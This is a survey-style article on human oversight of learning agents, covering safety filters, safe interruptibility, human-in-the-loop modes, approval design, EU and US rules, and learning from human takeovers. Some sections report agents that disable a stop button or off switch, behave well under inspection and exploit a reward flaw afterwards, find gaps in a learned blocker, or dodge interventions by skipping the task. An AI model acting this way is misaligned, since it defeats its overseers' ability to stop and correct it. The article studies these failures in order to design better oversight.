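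*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that a filter need not limit what the agent eventually achieves. The paper's perfect filter replaces every action after which a failure might become unavoidable and leaves all other actions alone. The agent learns in an environment that includes the filter. It can still follow the best safe policy there, since the filter never alters that policy's actions, and it cannot do better because only safe actions get through. A learning algorithm that finds the best policy in the filtered environment therefore does as well as the best safe policy. The proof requires that the agent starts in a safe state and that the same filter stays in place after training.

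In tests with a simulated car, a filter that simulated the consequences of each action allowed no safety violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The final rewards matched or exceeded those of agents trained without a filter. A filter that needed less computation because it relied on a learned estimate of safety allowed some violations.

Keeping the filter after training matters because the agent may never learn to avoid the danger by itself. With the filter on, an unsafe proposal and its safe replacement lead to the same reward and the same next state, so the agent has no reason to prefer the safe one. Abel and colleagues' penalty for blocked actions gives the agent a reason to prefer safe actions.

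### How stopping an agent can distort what it learns

A filter that blocks only catastrophic actions changes the task as its designers want, but stopping an agent for other reasons can change it in a way nobody wants. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes inside. It rains half the time. If the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, and it earns nothing.

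A learner that includes the shutdowns in its estimate values going outside at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so it stays inside. A learner that estimates the value as if it were never shut down gets 1, so it keeps going outside. The designers consider the outside boxes more important, so the second learner does what they intended, but it earns less than it could while the shutdowns continue.

One reason to accept the lower reward appears if the robot can tamper with its stop button. Suppose that disabling the button costs 0.2:

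| Option | Value when counting the stops | Value when ignoring the stops |
|---|---|---|
| Sort boxes inside | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Go outside | 0.5 | 1 |
| Disable the button, then go outside | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The learner that counts the stops now disables the button, while the one that ignores them would gain nothing by doing so. If a stop led to a higher reward, a learner that counted it would try to get stopped.

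Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data would give the right values here, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this can introduce its own bias. For example, if the person at the counter steps in mainly when the gripper is about to drop the bowl, the remaining runs make the task look safer than it is.

Penalising an agent for each intervention can also teach it to avoid interventions by not doing its task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes tests with a lander in which interventions depended on vertical speed, and even an expert's way of landing sometimes triggered them. An algorithm called RLIF, which gives a negative reward when an intervention starts, learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground. Another algorithm, RIFT, avoided them and still landed.

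### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy, and not as something the environment does to it. An interruption scheme has three parts. The initiation function $I(h)$ gives the probability that the history $h$ calls for an interruption, for instance because someone has pressed the button. The interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ says what the agent does while interrupted. The number $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent obeys the call at step $t$. If $\pi$ is the agent's ordinary policy, its actions follow

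$$\text{INT}^\theta(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + (1-\theta_t I(h))\,\pi(a \mid h).$$

The policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is a sequence $\theta_t$ that approaches 1 and for which, with probability 1,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^*(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t)\right] = 0.$$

The history $h_t$ includes all past interruptions. $V^*$ is the most reward the agent could expect from then on if nobody interrupted it again, and $V^\pi$ is the reward it would expect from following $\pi$ under the same condition. The definition requires the gap between $V^*$ and $V^\pi$ to disappear over time, so the agent eventually chooses as well as if no interruption would ever come again. A weaker version requires the gap to disappear only on average over time.

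The agent has to ignore some calls early on, because if it always stopped at the same point, it would never learn what lies beyond. One schedule that satisfies the proofs is $\theta_t = 1 - c/\log t$, with $c$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1, the agent still ignores about 7% of calls after a million steps, which would make the calls a poor emergency stop. A smaller $c$ reduces this share but also gives the agent fewer chances to explore.

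Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, show how a small difference in the update matters. Both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. After each step, which earns a reward $r$ and leads to a new state $s'$, they move the estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}}).$$

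Once the warehouse robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. Q-learning uses the better of the two whatever happens next, so it values going outside at 1, ignoring discounting. Sarsa uses the action that actually comes next, which is a shutdown half the time, so its estimate settles around 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Their fix, Safe Sarsa, draws the next action in the update from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption forces a different one.

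Q-learning can ignore the shutdown if the software records that the robot shut down, but it too arrives at 0.5 if the software records that the robot carried a box and earned nothing.

The proofs for both algorithms assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, as well as bounded rewards and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state despite the interruptions, even as its own exploration declines towards zero. A bowl that can break violates the assumption about reachable states. The guarantee also doesn't cover how long the agent takes to converge or how it behaves before then. For a much broader class of environments, Orseau and Armstrong prove the weaker version of the property, but only for an idealised agent that no computer could run.

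"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves scheduled interruptions as an open problem. Suppose a robot arm shuts down at two o'clock every night. If it is holding a bowl, its operator would want it to put the bowl down first, but an agent that acts as if no interruption will ever come has no reason to. Ignoring the possibility of a stop therefore works better when a person stops the agent in response to its behavior than when the stop is scheduled.

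"Interruptible" has other meanings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it to mean that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls. An agent that meets this definition could still learn to avoid the places where people press its stop button. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) uses the word for web agents that adapt when a user changes the request halfway through.

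### Agents whose actions are modified

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study a more general case, the modified-action Markov decision process. This is an ordinary decision process with an extra function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ takes place in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. The function can depend on the whole policy, not just the proposed action, so it can describe a supervisor who inspects an agent before letting it act, as well as a worn motor.

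Langlois and Everitt show that an agent's response to having its actions modified depends on what its learning algorithm optimises. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, which uses the same kind of update as Safe Sarsa, solve the task as if nothing modified their actions. Empirical Sarsa learns from the actions actually taken, so it accounts for future modifications but not for a modification of its current action. Evolution strategies compare whole policies by total reward, so they account for both.

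In their main experiment, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the run, which costs 3. The algorithms learned the same policies in all 100 training runs, and the rules of the task give their average rewards:

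| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and never exploited the flaw would average 1.8. Evolution strategies averaged more by behaving well during the inspection and exploiting the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the agents with the lowest reward may be preferable, because they make the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor.

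However, ignoring modifications can lead an agent to choose badly. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it because they ignored the randomness, as they would an interruption. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it. In a separate test with an off switch, the first two algorithms left the switch alone and the other two disabled it. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which corrects the causal diagram for these processes, also notes that it is generally suboptimal for an agent to ignore how its decisions get overridden.

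Designers can sometimes get both cases right by choosing which action to record. If they log the executed action for interruptions and the intended action for drunken stumbling, Q-learning ignores the interruptions and learns to avoid the whisky. This works only if the stumbling depends only on the agent's choice in its current state.

### Handing control back

An interruption can also affect a policy that has stopped learning, through its memory. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) study a simulated drone that flies through traffic and keeps a running summary of its observations as memory. During training, they leave interrupted steps out of the part of the update that rewards or discourages particular actions, so the policy gets no credit or blame for manoeuvres it didn't choose. But its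 memory still includes the results of those manoeuvres.

Each simulated flight ran twice from the same starting conditions, once with an override and once without. In one set of tests, a single override of 20 steps turned a success into a failure in 48% of pairs. Splitting the 20 steps into four short overrides reduced this to about 30%. Part of the harm comes from the new position the supervisor leaves the drone in. The drone's memory also contributes, since transplanting it from an interrupted flight into an undisturbed one increased collisions. Erasing the memory when control returned made matters worse, because it also erased useful information.

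Giving the policy a signal whenever a supervisor had replaced its action helped. In the main comparison, where overrides followed a schedule, the best design cut the share of flights lost to interruptions from 23% to 7%. When the supervisor instead stepped in because other traffic came too close, the standard policy lost about 47% of flights and the new designs lost between 24% and 47%, so interventions made for a good reason can cause the same problem.

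### Training a model to do a person's blocking

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues wanted an agent to learn without a single catastrophe and without a person watching forever. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched the agent play a slowed-down video game. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over from the person for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

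Saunders and colleagues defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the Blocker oversaw them, there were no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

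The Blocker had to keep running. Agents that received penalties without any blocking never stopped causing catastrophes, and even after mastering Pong, the protected agent still attempted about 1.2 catastrophes per 100 episodes. The attempts stopped when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take its most probable action. This suggests that further training was overwriting what the agent had learned about the danger.

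Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment let the agent repeat part of the first level, where points came more easily than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It went to the top right corner of the screen, which looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and waited there for the Coyote. The researchers then spent twenty minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

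Oh and colleagues' perfect filter would have no such gaps, but a learned filter usually has some. An agent that keeps exploring while the filter stays the same has a long time to find them. *UniIntervene++* (2026) instead trains an intervention agent alongside the policy, so both keep learning, with a person as backup.

The agent could also avoid each catastrophe in these games at the last moment, so the person only had to recognise immediate danger. Abel and colleagues point out that a person overseeing a fast car must see the danger well before the crash.

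Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ the number of catastrophe examples the Blocker needs. For Pong this gives 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The figure is low because a new agent attempts catastrophes often. If the agent had already learned to avoid most of them, $\rho$ would be about 100,000 and the same 120 examples would take 110 days to collect. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and dangerous ledges, an agent might need 100 million frames just to reach all the ledges, and watching it would take a person at least a year.

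## Human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

Saunders and colleagues slowed their games down because nobody could have reacted in time at full speed. A catastrophic move still went ahead unless the person watching replaced it. A stricter design would have paused the game before every move until someone approved it.

These arrangements have names, which depend on what happens if the person does nothing:

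| Mode | If the person does nothing | At the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The action waits. | The arm stops above the bowl and closes its gripper only after the person presses "approve". |
| Human on the loop | The action goes ahead, although the person could have stopped or changed it. | The arm works by itself while the person keeps a hand on the stop button. |
| Human out of the loop | The action goes ahead, and nobody could have stopped it in time. | The arm works at night in an empty room. |

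*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. Nothing gets through a gate until someone opens it, whereas a switch redirects a process that would otherwise run by itself. When a person on the loop stops an action, the outcome depends on them as much as it would on an approver. The modes differ in what happens when the person does nothing, so a recording of one stopped action doesn't show which mode was in use.

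Whether a person is on the loop or out of it depends partly on whether they can react in time. Someone who needs three seconds to notice a problem and press stop is on the loop while a robot arm moves slowly across a counter, but out of the loop when a bowl slips and hits the floor in half a second.

### Aviation, weapons and machine learning

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the term "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and the loop is different in each field.

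In aviation, the loop is the control loop. A pilot flying by hand watches the aircraft and moves the controls, while a pilot using an autopilot only watches. Researchers who study pilots use "out of the loop" to describe a lack of awareness. A pilot who has lost track of what the aircraft is doing is out of the loop, even if they are sitting at the controls and could take over at any moment.

Supervisory control, a related idea from industrial plants, takes two forms. In the first, the operator lets a process run and adjusts it from time to time, and is therefore on the loop. In the second, the process carries out one instruction, reports back and waits for the next. The operator is then in the loop for each instruction, but not for the steps within it.

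With weapons, the loop is the decision to use force. A weapon with a person in the loop attacks only targets that a person has selected. If the person is on the loop, the weapon selects targets itself and an operator can call off the attack. Baum and Laux note that the distinction is directly relevant to whether the use of force is lawful.

In machine learning, a "human in the loop" usually helps train the model. In active learning, for example, the software selects the examples it is least certain about for a person to label. That person affects what the model learns but may have no control over what it does afterwards. A self-driving car trained this way could have a human in the loop in the machine-learning sense even if nobody could stop it on the road.

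Mitchell and colleagues argue that the user of a modern AI agent is now expected to do all three jobs: prevent accidents, authorise consequential actions and supply feedback that developers may use for training.

Other papers add terms or use existing ones more narrowly. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) lists a fourth term, "human in command", for people who determine at a high level how a system works. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, follow earlier work in using "human in the loop" only where the AI drives the decisions and brings people in selectively. When a doctor reads an AI's analysis and then chooses the treatment, they would call it "AI in the loop". By the definitions in the table, the doctor is in the loop, because there is no treatment until the doctor chooses one.

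### Approving a plan and looking away

Suppose a coding agent proposes twelve steps for moving a database, and the user reads the plan, approves it and leaves. The user is in the loop because nothing runs without their approval. But once the first step starts, the supervision is open-loop, because the user can't respond to what happens during the run. If the third step copies only half the records, the later steps go ahead unless the agent notices the error.

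All three modes can go with either kind of supervision:

| Mode | Open-loop supervision during the run | Closed-loop supervision |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The person approves a whole plan and leaves. | The person approves each step after seeing the result of the one before. |
| On the loop | The person halts the arm every ten minutes to reset the counter, whatever it is doing. | The person watches and presses stop when the arm fumbles. |
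| Out of the loop | The person sets a speed limit in the morning and goes home. | The person reads the log each evening and changes the next day's limit. |

The person who reads the log can't affect any action in it, but the log affects how the arm behaves tomorrow. Baum and Laux count this person as "asynchronously" on the loop, because their test is whether the person can correct the process as a whole, including its future behaviour. Someone who sets limits in advance also counts, provided they can inspect the results and revise the limits. The definitions used here apply to one action at a time. Both approaches are reasonable, but someone who is only asynchronously on the loop can't stop a harmful action as it happens.

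Baum and Laux suggest that limits set in advance may still work for AI agents that act too fast, too opaquely or too often for anyone to correct them as they go. The approved database plan could include a row-count check as one such limit. This would close the agent's control loop, while the user's supervision would stay open-loop.

### Vetoes, unread prompts and remote advice

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a widely used scale of automation. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. Baum and Laux point out that the scale presents this as one more increase in the machine's authority, although it changes what happens when the person does nothing: the action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

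A veto window can also be too short to use. If a coding agent displays each command for five seconds and a careful reading takes thirty, the person can veto only what looks wrong at a glance and is out of the loop for everything else. An "approval request" that expires after a minute keeps the person in the loop if the action then doesn't happen, but if the action goes ahead, the request was a veto window despite its label.

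A user who clicks "approve" without reading is also in the loop, because the action waits for the click. Baum and Laux accept this, and conclude that being in the loop is not the same as overseeing. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and is in a position to intervene to substantially reduce its risks. Someone who approves everything unread does not meet that standard, though someone on the loop may. If the user gets tired of the prompts and selects "always allow", later commands no longer wait for approval, and the user is on the loop at best.

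A vehicle that asks for remote advice is harder to classify because it makes several decisions at once. A driverless car might stop behind a parked lorry and ask a remote operator whether to cross the centre line. If it waits for the answer, the operator is in the loop for that decision, even though the car does all the steering. If it would go ahead after a minute without an answer, the operator is on the loop. If a child runs into the road while the car is crossing, the operator is out of the loop for the decision to brake, because no message would arrive in time.

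So the mode of oversight applies to each decision, and one vehicle can have all three modes. Baum and Laux describe a similar car that needs confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless someone overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. A person can only adjust the sensitivity of the emergency braking beforehand.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Which mode lets fewer harmful actions through depends on how well people perform in each. In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 400 actions a day, 4 of which are harmful.

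A person in the loop who spends 30 seconds reviewing each action needs 200 minutes a day, or about 40% of an eight-hour day. If the person catches 90% of the harmful actions, 0.4 a day get through, or two in a working week.

With a person on the loop, an automatic monitor flags 80% of the harmful actions, and the person stops 75% of those in time. Together they stop 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%, so 1.6 a day get through. If the monitor also flags 5% of the harmless actions, the person gets about 23 alerts a day and, at 30 seconds each, spends about 12 minutes on them.

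Approval looks much safer here, but only if reviewers stay alert through 400 decisions of which 396 are fine. If tired reviewers catch only half of the harmful actions, 2 a day get through and the order reverses. In general, if reviewers catch a share $c$, the monitor flags a share $f$ and the person stops a share $s$ of what it flags, approval lets less through only when

$$c > f \times s.$$

In this example reviewers have to catch more than 60%.

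In a mixed arrangement, the person decides whether to approve each action that is hard to undo and relies on the monitor for the rest. Suppose that 40 of the 400 actions are hard to undo, and that these include 3 of the 4 harmful ones. At a 90% catch rate, an average of 0.3 hard-to-undo harmful actions and 0.4 other harmful actions get through.

| Arrangement | Human time per day | Harmful actions that get through |
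|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | None | 4 |
| On the loop | 12 minutes | 1.6 |
| In the loop, alert reviewers | 200 minutes | 0.4 |
| In the loop, tired reviewers | 200 minutes | 2 |
| In the loop for 40 actions, on the loop for 360 | 29 minutes | 0.7 |

The mixed arrangement lets through more harm in total than alert review of everything, but the same number of harmful actions that are hard to undo. It takes about a seventh of the time, which probably makes a 90% catch rate easier to keep up. But someone has to know in advance which actions are hard to undo.

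### When to ask, whom and about what

Some people who write instructions for coding agents already ask for human approval only for certain actions. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, classified 50 "loops" from the Loop Library, a public catalogue. Each loop is a reusable specification of what an agent should achieve, how it should check its work and when it should stop, so that nobody has to prompt it at every step. Eighteen of the loops (36%) include human approval, mostly for actions that destroy something, touch production systems, involve money or have effects outside the project. Only one loop relies mainly on a person to check the results.

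This evidence is modest. Macedo classified the loops alone, and they came from one catalogue that isn't a random sample. The loops show where their authors wanted approval, but not whether approval ever stopped a mistake. A loop without an approval step may still have someone present, since people start 78% of the loops by hand.

Cheng and Cheng divide the design of approvals into four questions:

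- When should the agent ask? Their triggers include large financial or operational consequences, low confidence, unfamiliar cases and legal requirements.
- Whom should it ask? A payment may need a manager from the right reporting line, and a compliance question may need a designated officer.
- What should the person do? They might approve or reject the action, supply missing information, or just keep an eye on it.
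- Which channel should carry the request? A text message suits an urgent decision, and email suits one that can wait.

They recommend putting all of this in a separate component that every agent in an organisation shares. The agent sends it a request describing the state of the task, the proposed action, its confidence and any constraints, then resumes when the answer arrives. The organisation can then change a spending threshold in one place instead of in dozens of workflows. The confidence trigger is the weakest part of the scheme, because an agent that is confident but wrong won't trigger it.

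A long run of approvals is harder to interpret. Cheng and Cheng suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, the organisation may be able to automate those decisions safely. Mitchell and colleagues would first look at how long the reviews took. If reviewers spend less and less time on each review but approve at the same rate, they may have stopped paying attention, in which case their approvals are very weak evidence about the agent.

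Planted errors can help to tell these apart. The organisation inserts known mistakes into the agent's output and counts how many the reviewers catch. In the example above, this would give a rough estimate of $c$. If a reviewer caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimate would be 60%, exactly the break-even value, with a 95% interval from about 39% to 78%.

Mitchell and colleagues collect many other measures from research on automation and human–computer interaction. Reviewers can record their own decision before seeing the agent's. The agent can offer several options instead of one to accept or reject. It can also finish a group of related changes and show them together. Software can check whatever needs no judgement. Employers can rotate reviewers between tasks and make sure that whoever approves an action doesn't benefit from it.

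Some of these measures conflict with other aims. Tracking how carefully people review is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could use the data to rate staff. People may also dislike systems that slow them down. The paper argues for combining the measures but doesn't test how well any combination works with agents.

### Undoing actions and changing course

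A reviewer can respond more slowly if an action is easy to undo. Suppose an agent's "delete" command moves files to a bin that empties after thirty days. Someone who reads the log the next morning can still prevent the loss. A ten-minute delay before emails leave the outbox works the same way. Such delays can move a person from out of the loop to on the loop without requiring faster reactions, because a correction only has to arrive before the action takes its final effect.

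People also need ways to intervene that don't end the whole task. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a car that parks itself. The driver notices that it is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree, and has several options:

- take the wheel and park by hand
- stand between the car and the tree, so that the sensors detect an obstacle
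- tell the car to turn back earlier than usual on this occasion
- press a button each time the car should change direction, and leave the rest to the car.

If the driver instead sees a group of small children approaching, the driver only needs to pause the car and let it resume once they have passed.

People have a similar range of options when a system produces a written decision. If a monitoring system reports that a pump needs replacing, the plant operator can reject the report or raise the alarm threshold for that pump. Before relying on the higher threshold, the operator can check whether the system would still have given the warning in past cases where it was right.

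Herrmann uses the term "intervention interface" for a design that supports all of these. It shows the relevant parts of the process, suggests possible steps, and makes an intervention easy to start, finish and revise. Interventions are temporary by definition. The automation takes over again after a set time or event, so nobody has to remember to switch it back on. If users repeatedly have to intervene in the same way, Herrmann thinks the organisation should reconfigure or replace the system.

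Automatic resumption can also be dangerous, for example if a pause ends after thirty seconds while the children are still behind the car. Herrmann therefore wants users to see clearly whether the automation has resumed. Even then, the handover may go badly. In Conrad and colleagues' simulations, the drone often failed after regaining control.

### One person and many robots

Baum and Laux mention a safety operator who oversees a fleet of warehouse robots from a dashboard. The operator watches camera feeds and fleet-wide figures and steps in when something looks wrong. Whether help comes soon enough depends on the operator's reaction time and, when there are many robots, also on how long a problem waits while the operator handles others.

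Here is another example with invented numbers. Each robot works for an hour on average before it gets stuck, and a person then needs two minutes on average to free it. Robots that are stuck stop and wait. If both times vary randomly, in the way queueing theory usually assumes, one person can expect the following:

| Robots | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
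| 20 | 62% | 2.5 minutes |
| 30 | 87% | 7 minutes |
| 40 | 99% | 19 minutes |

Doubling the fleet from 20 to 40 robots makes the wait more than seven times as long. For robots that stop safely, the longer wait mainly reduces output, and in a fleet of 40 each robot would stand still for about a quarter of the time. But if the robots keep moving while they wait, the person may be on the loop for the robot at the front of the queue and out of the loop for those further back.

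The order in which robots get help therefore matters. Fleet-DAgger, a family of algorithms from 2022 that extends interactive imitation learning to fleets, ranks the robots by priority and assigns the available people to those at the top. A robot about to drop a bowl could then get help before one that has stood safely in a corner for longer. As with Cheng and Cheng's confidence trigger, this works only if the software can recognise which robots are in trouble.

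### What the rules require

The main European rule is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, intervene, and interpret, override or disregard the system's outputs. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. Baum and Laux read this as requiring people who can actually act on the loop, rather than requiring someone to approve every decision.

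As adopted in 2024, Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. It requires at least two competent people in the loop, who must separately confirm a match before the organisation using the system may act on it. Some uses in policing, migration and border control are exempt from this requirement.

These duties do not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law amending the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the high-risk systems listed by use in Annex III. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products.

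By contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which Baum and Laux read as calling for a person in the loop. They argue that a perfunctory approval could satisfy this wording, so a well-designed arrangement under the AI Act's Article 14 may protect people better even though nobody approves each decision. Whether a person is in the loop also depends on which decision is being assessed. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A bank employee who later relies on the score may therefore be in the loop for the loan but not for the score.

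In the UK, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a parliamentary report published on 14 September, calls for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, though its recommendations are not law. On automated decisions, it says the mere presence of a person in the loop is "not enough to constitute meaningful human involvement or intervention" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output.

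It is hard to tell from outside whether a reviewer's judgement is independent of the system. Baum and Laux suggest asking whether the person could have reached the same judgement without it. A judge who sees a risk score but also weighs the facts of the case could have done so. After years of responding to an early-warning system, a hospital doctor may recognise danger largely through its alerts, and so may overlook the same patients it does. Crick adds that reviewers need permission to disagree with the system and enough time to do so. The person affected by the decision also needs to know that AI played a part, or they have no reason to challenge it.

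US policy on weapons is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The version issued in January 2023 does not require a person in the loop. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its categories nevertheless correspond closely to the three modes:

| Category in the directive | What the weapon does once activated | Mode |
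|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | It engages only targets that an operator has selected. | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | It selects and engages targets, and an operator can halt the attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. | On the loop |
| Other autonomous | It selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. | Out of the loop |

After launch, a semi-autonomous weapon may find its selected target by itself, and the operator may have no way to call it back. In that case, the operator is in the loop for choosing the target but out of the loop for the strike. The user who approved the database plan and went to lunch was in a similar position.

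The categories are disputed, and people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the categories instead of starting again. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports a first step in Congress toward rules on these weapons.

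## Training robots through human takeovers

When a person takes over a robot with a joystick to save a slipping bowl, the software can record the correction and train the robot's policy on it. Takeovers happen where the policy goes wrong, so these recordings cover situations that ordinary demonstrations miss. Current methods still rely on ideas from a few papers published between 2018 and 2023, which differ in who starts the takeover and in what the robot learns from it.

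### Who decides when to take over

In DAgger, the demonstrator names the right action while the policy may still be in control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, let the demonstrator take over completely instead. The letters HG stand for "human-gated", because the person decides when control changes hands:

1. Train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Run the policy while a person watches.
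3. When the robot gets into an unsafe situation, the person takes control, brings it back to safety and returns control.
4. Add the observations and actions from the takeover to the training data, but not the rest of the run.
5. Retrain the policy on all the data and repeat.

In simulated driving tests, DAgger switched control at random between the human driver and the learned policy, and its policies became unstable in later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the drivers felt a lag and changed how they steered.

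They also tested the methods on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The policy trained by behaviour cloning left the road six times and had one collision. The DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The test used only five arrangements of obstacles, so they treat the results as a reason for further trials.

A human-gated method needs someone to watch the whole time. Kelly and colleagues consider their method unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognise danger and react. In a robot-gated method, the software alerts the person when help is needed, so they can do something else in between.

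Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, have the robot ask when a state is either novel or risky. To measure novelty, they train several policies on different samples of the data and check how much their actions disagree. To measure risk, they train a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the discounted probability of reaching the goal after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If $\pi(s)$ is the policy's action, then

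$$\text{Risk}(s) = 1 - Q(s,\pi(s)).$$

A gripper just above the bowl's rim may be in a familiar position, so novelty would be low, but risk could be high because a few millimetres may decide whether the grasp works.

The supervisor chooses a budget, such as asking for help at 1% of steps. The software sets each threshold so that 1% of the states the robot has already visited lie above it. Control returns to the robot when its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is below its median. This stricter condition makes takeovers longer but less frequent.

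In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg:

| Method | Takeovers per training run | Human-controlled steps per training run | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger needed fewer takeovers than HG-DAgger, but the person controlled the robot for more than twice as many steps. Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as the number of takeovers multiplied by the sum of the switching time and the length of a takeover. With the figures in the table, ThriftyDAgger burdens the supervisor less only if each switch takes longer than about 38 steps. This comparison leaves out the time HG-DAgger's supervisor spends watching. The extra human-controlled steps also gave ThriftyDAgger more training examples, so its higher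 success rate may not come only from better-timed takeovers.

Ten study participants each oversaw three simulated robots. They watched all three continuously when using HG-DAgger, but played a card-matching game until a robot signaled for help when using ThriftyDAgger. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, so help signals seem particularly useful when one person oversees several robots.

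### Copying, penalties and reinforcement learning

Both methods train the policy to copy the person's corrective actions. This works well if the person is good at the task, but the policy also learns to copy clumsy corrections. Too many takeovers can also distort the training data. In *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA on equal amounts of ordinary demonstrations and takeovers. On two of their three tasks, it did worse than the original policy, which they attribute to training too heavily on situations where people had intervened.

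*RLIF* (2023) penalises the start of each takeover, so the policy learns from the person's decision to step in. The person has to recognise when something is going wrong, such as a bowl slipping from the robot's grip, but doesn't need to be good at correcting it. The method also needs no separate reward for completing the task.

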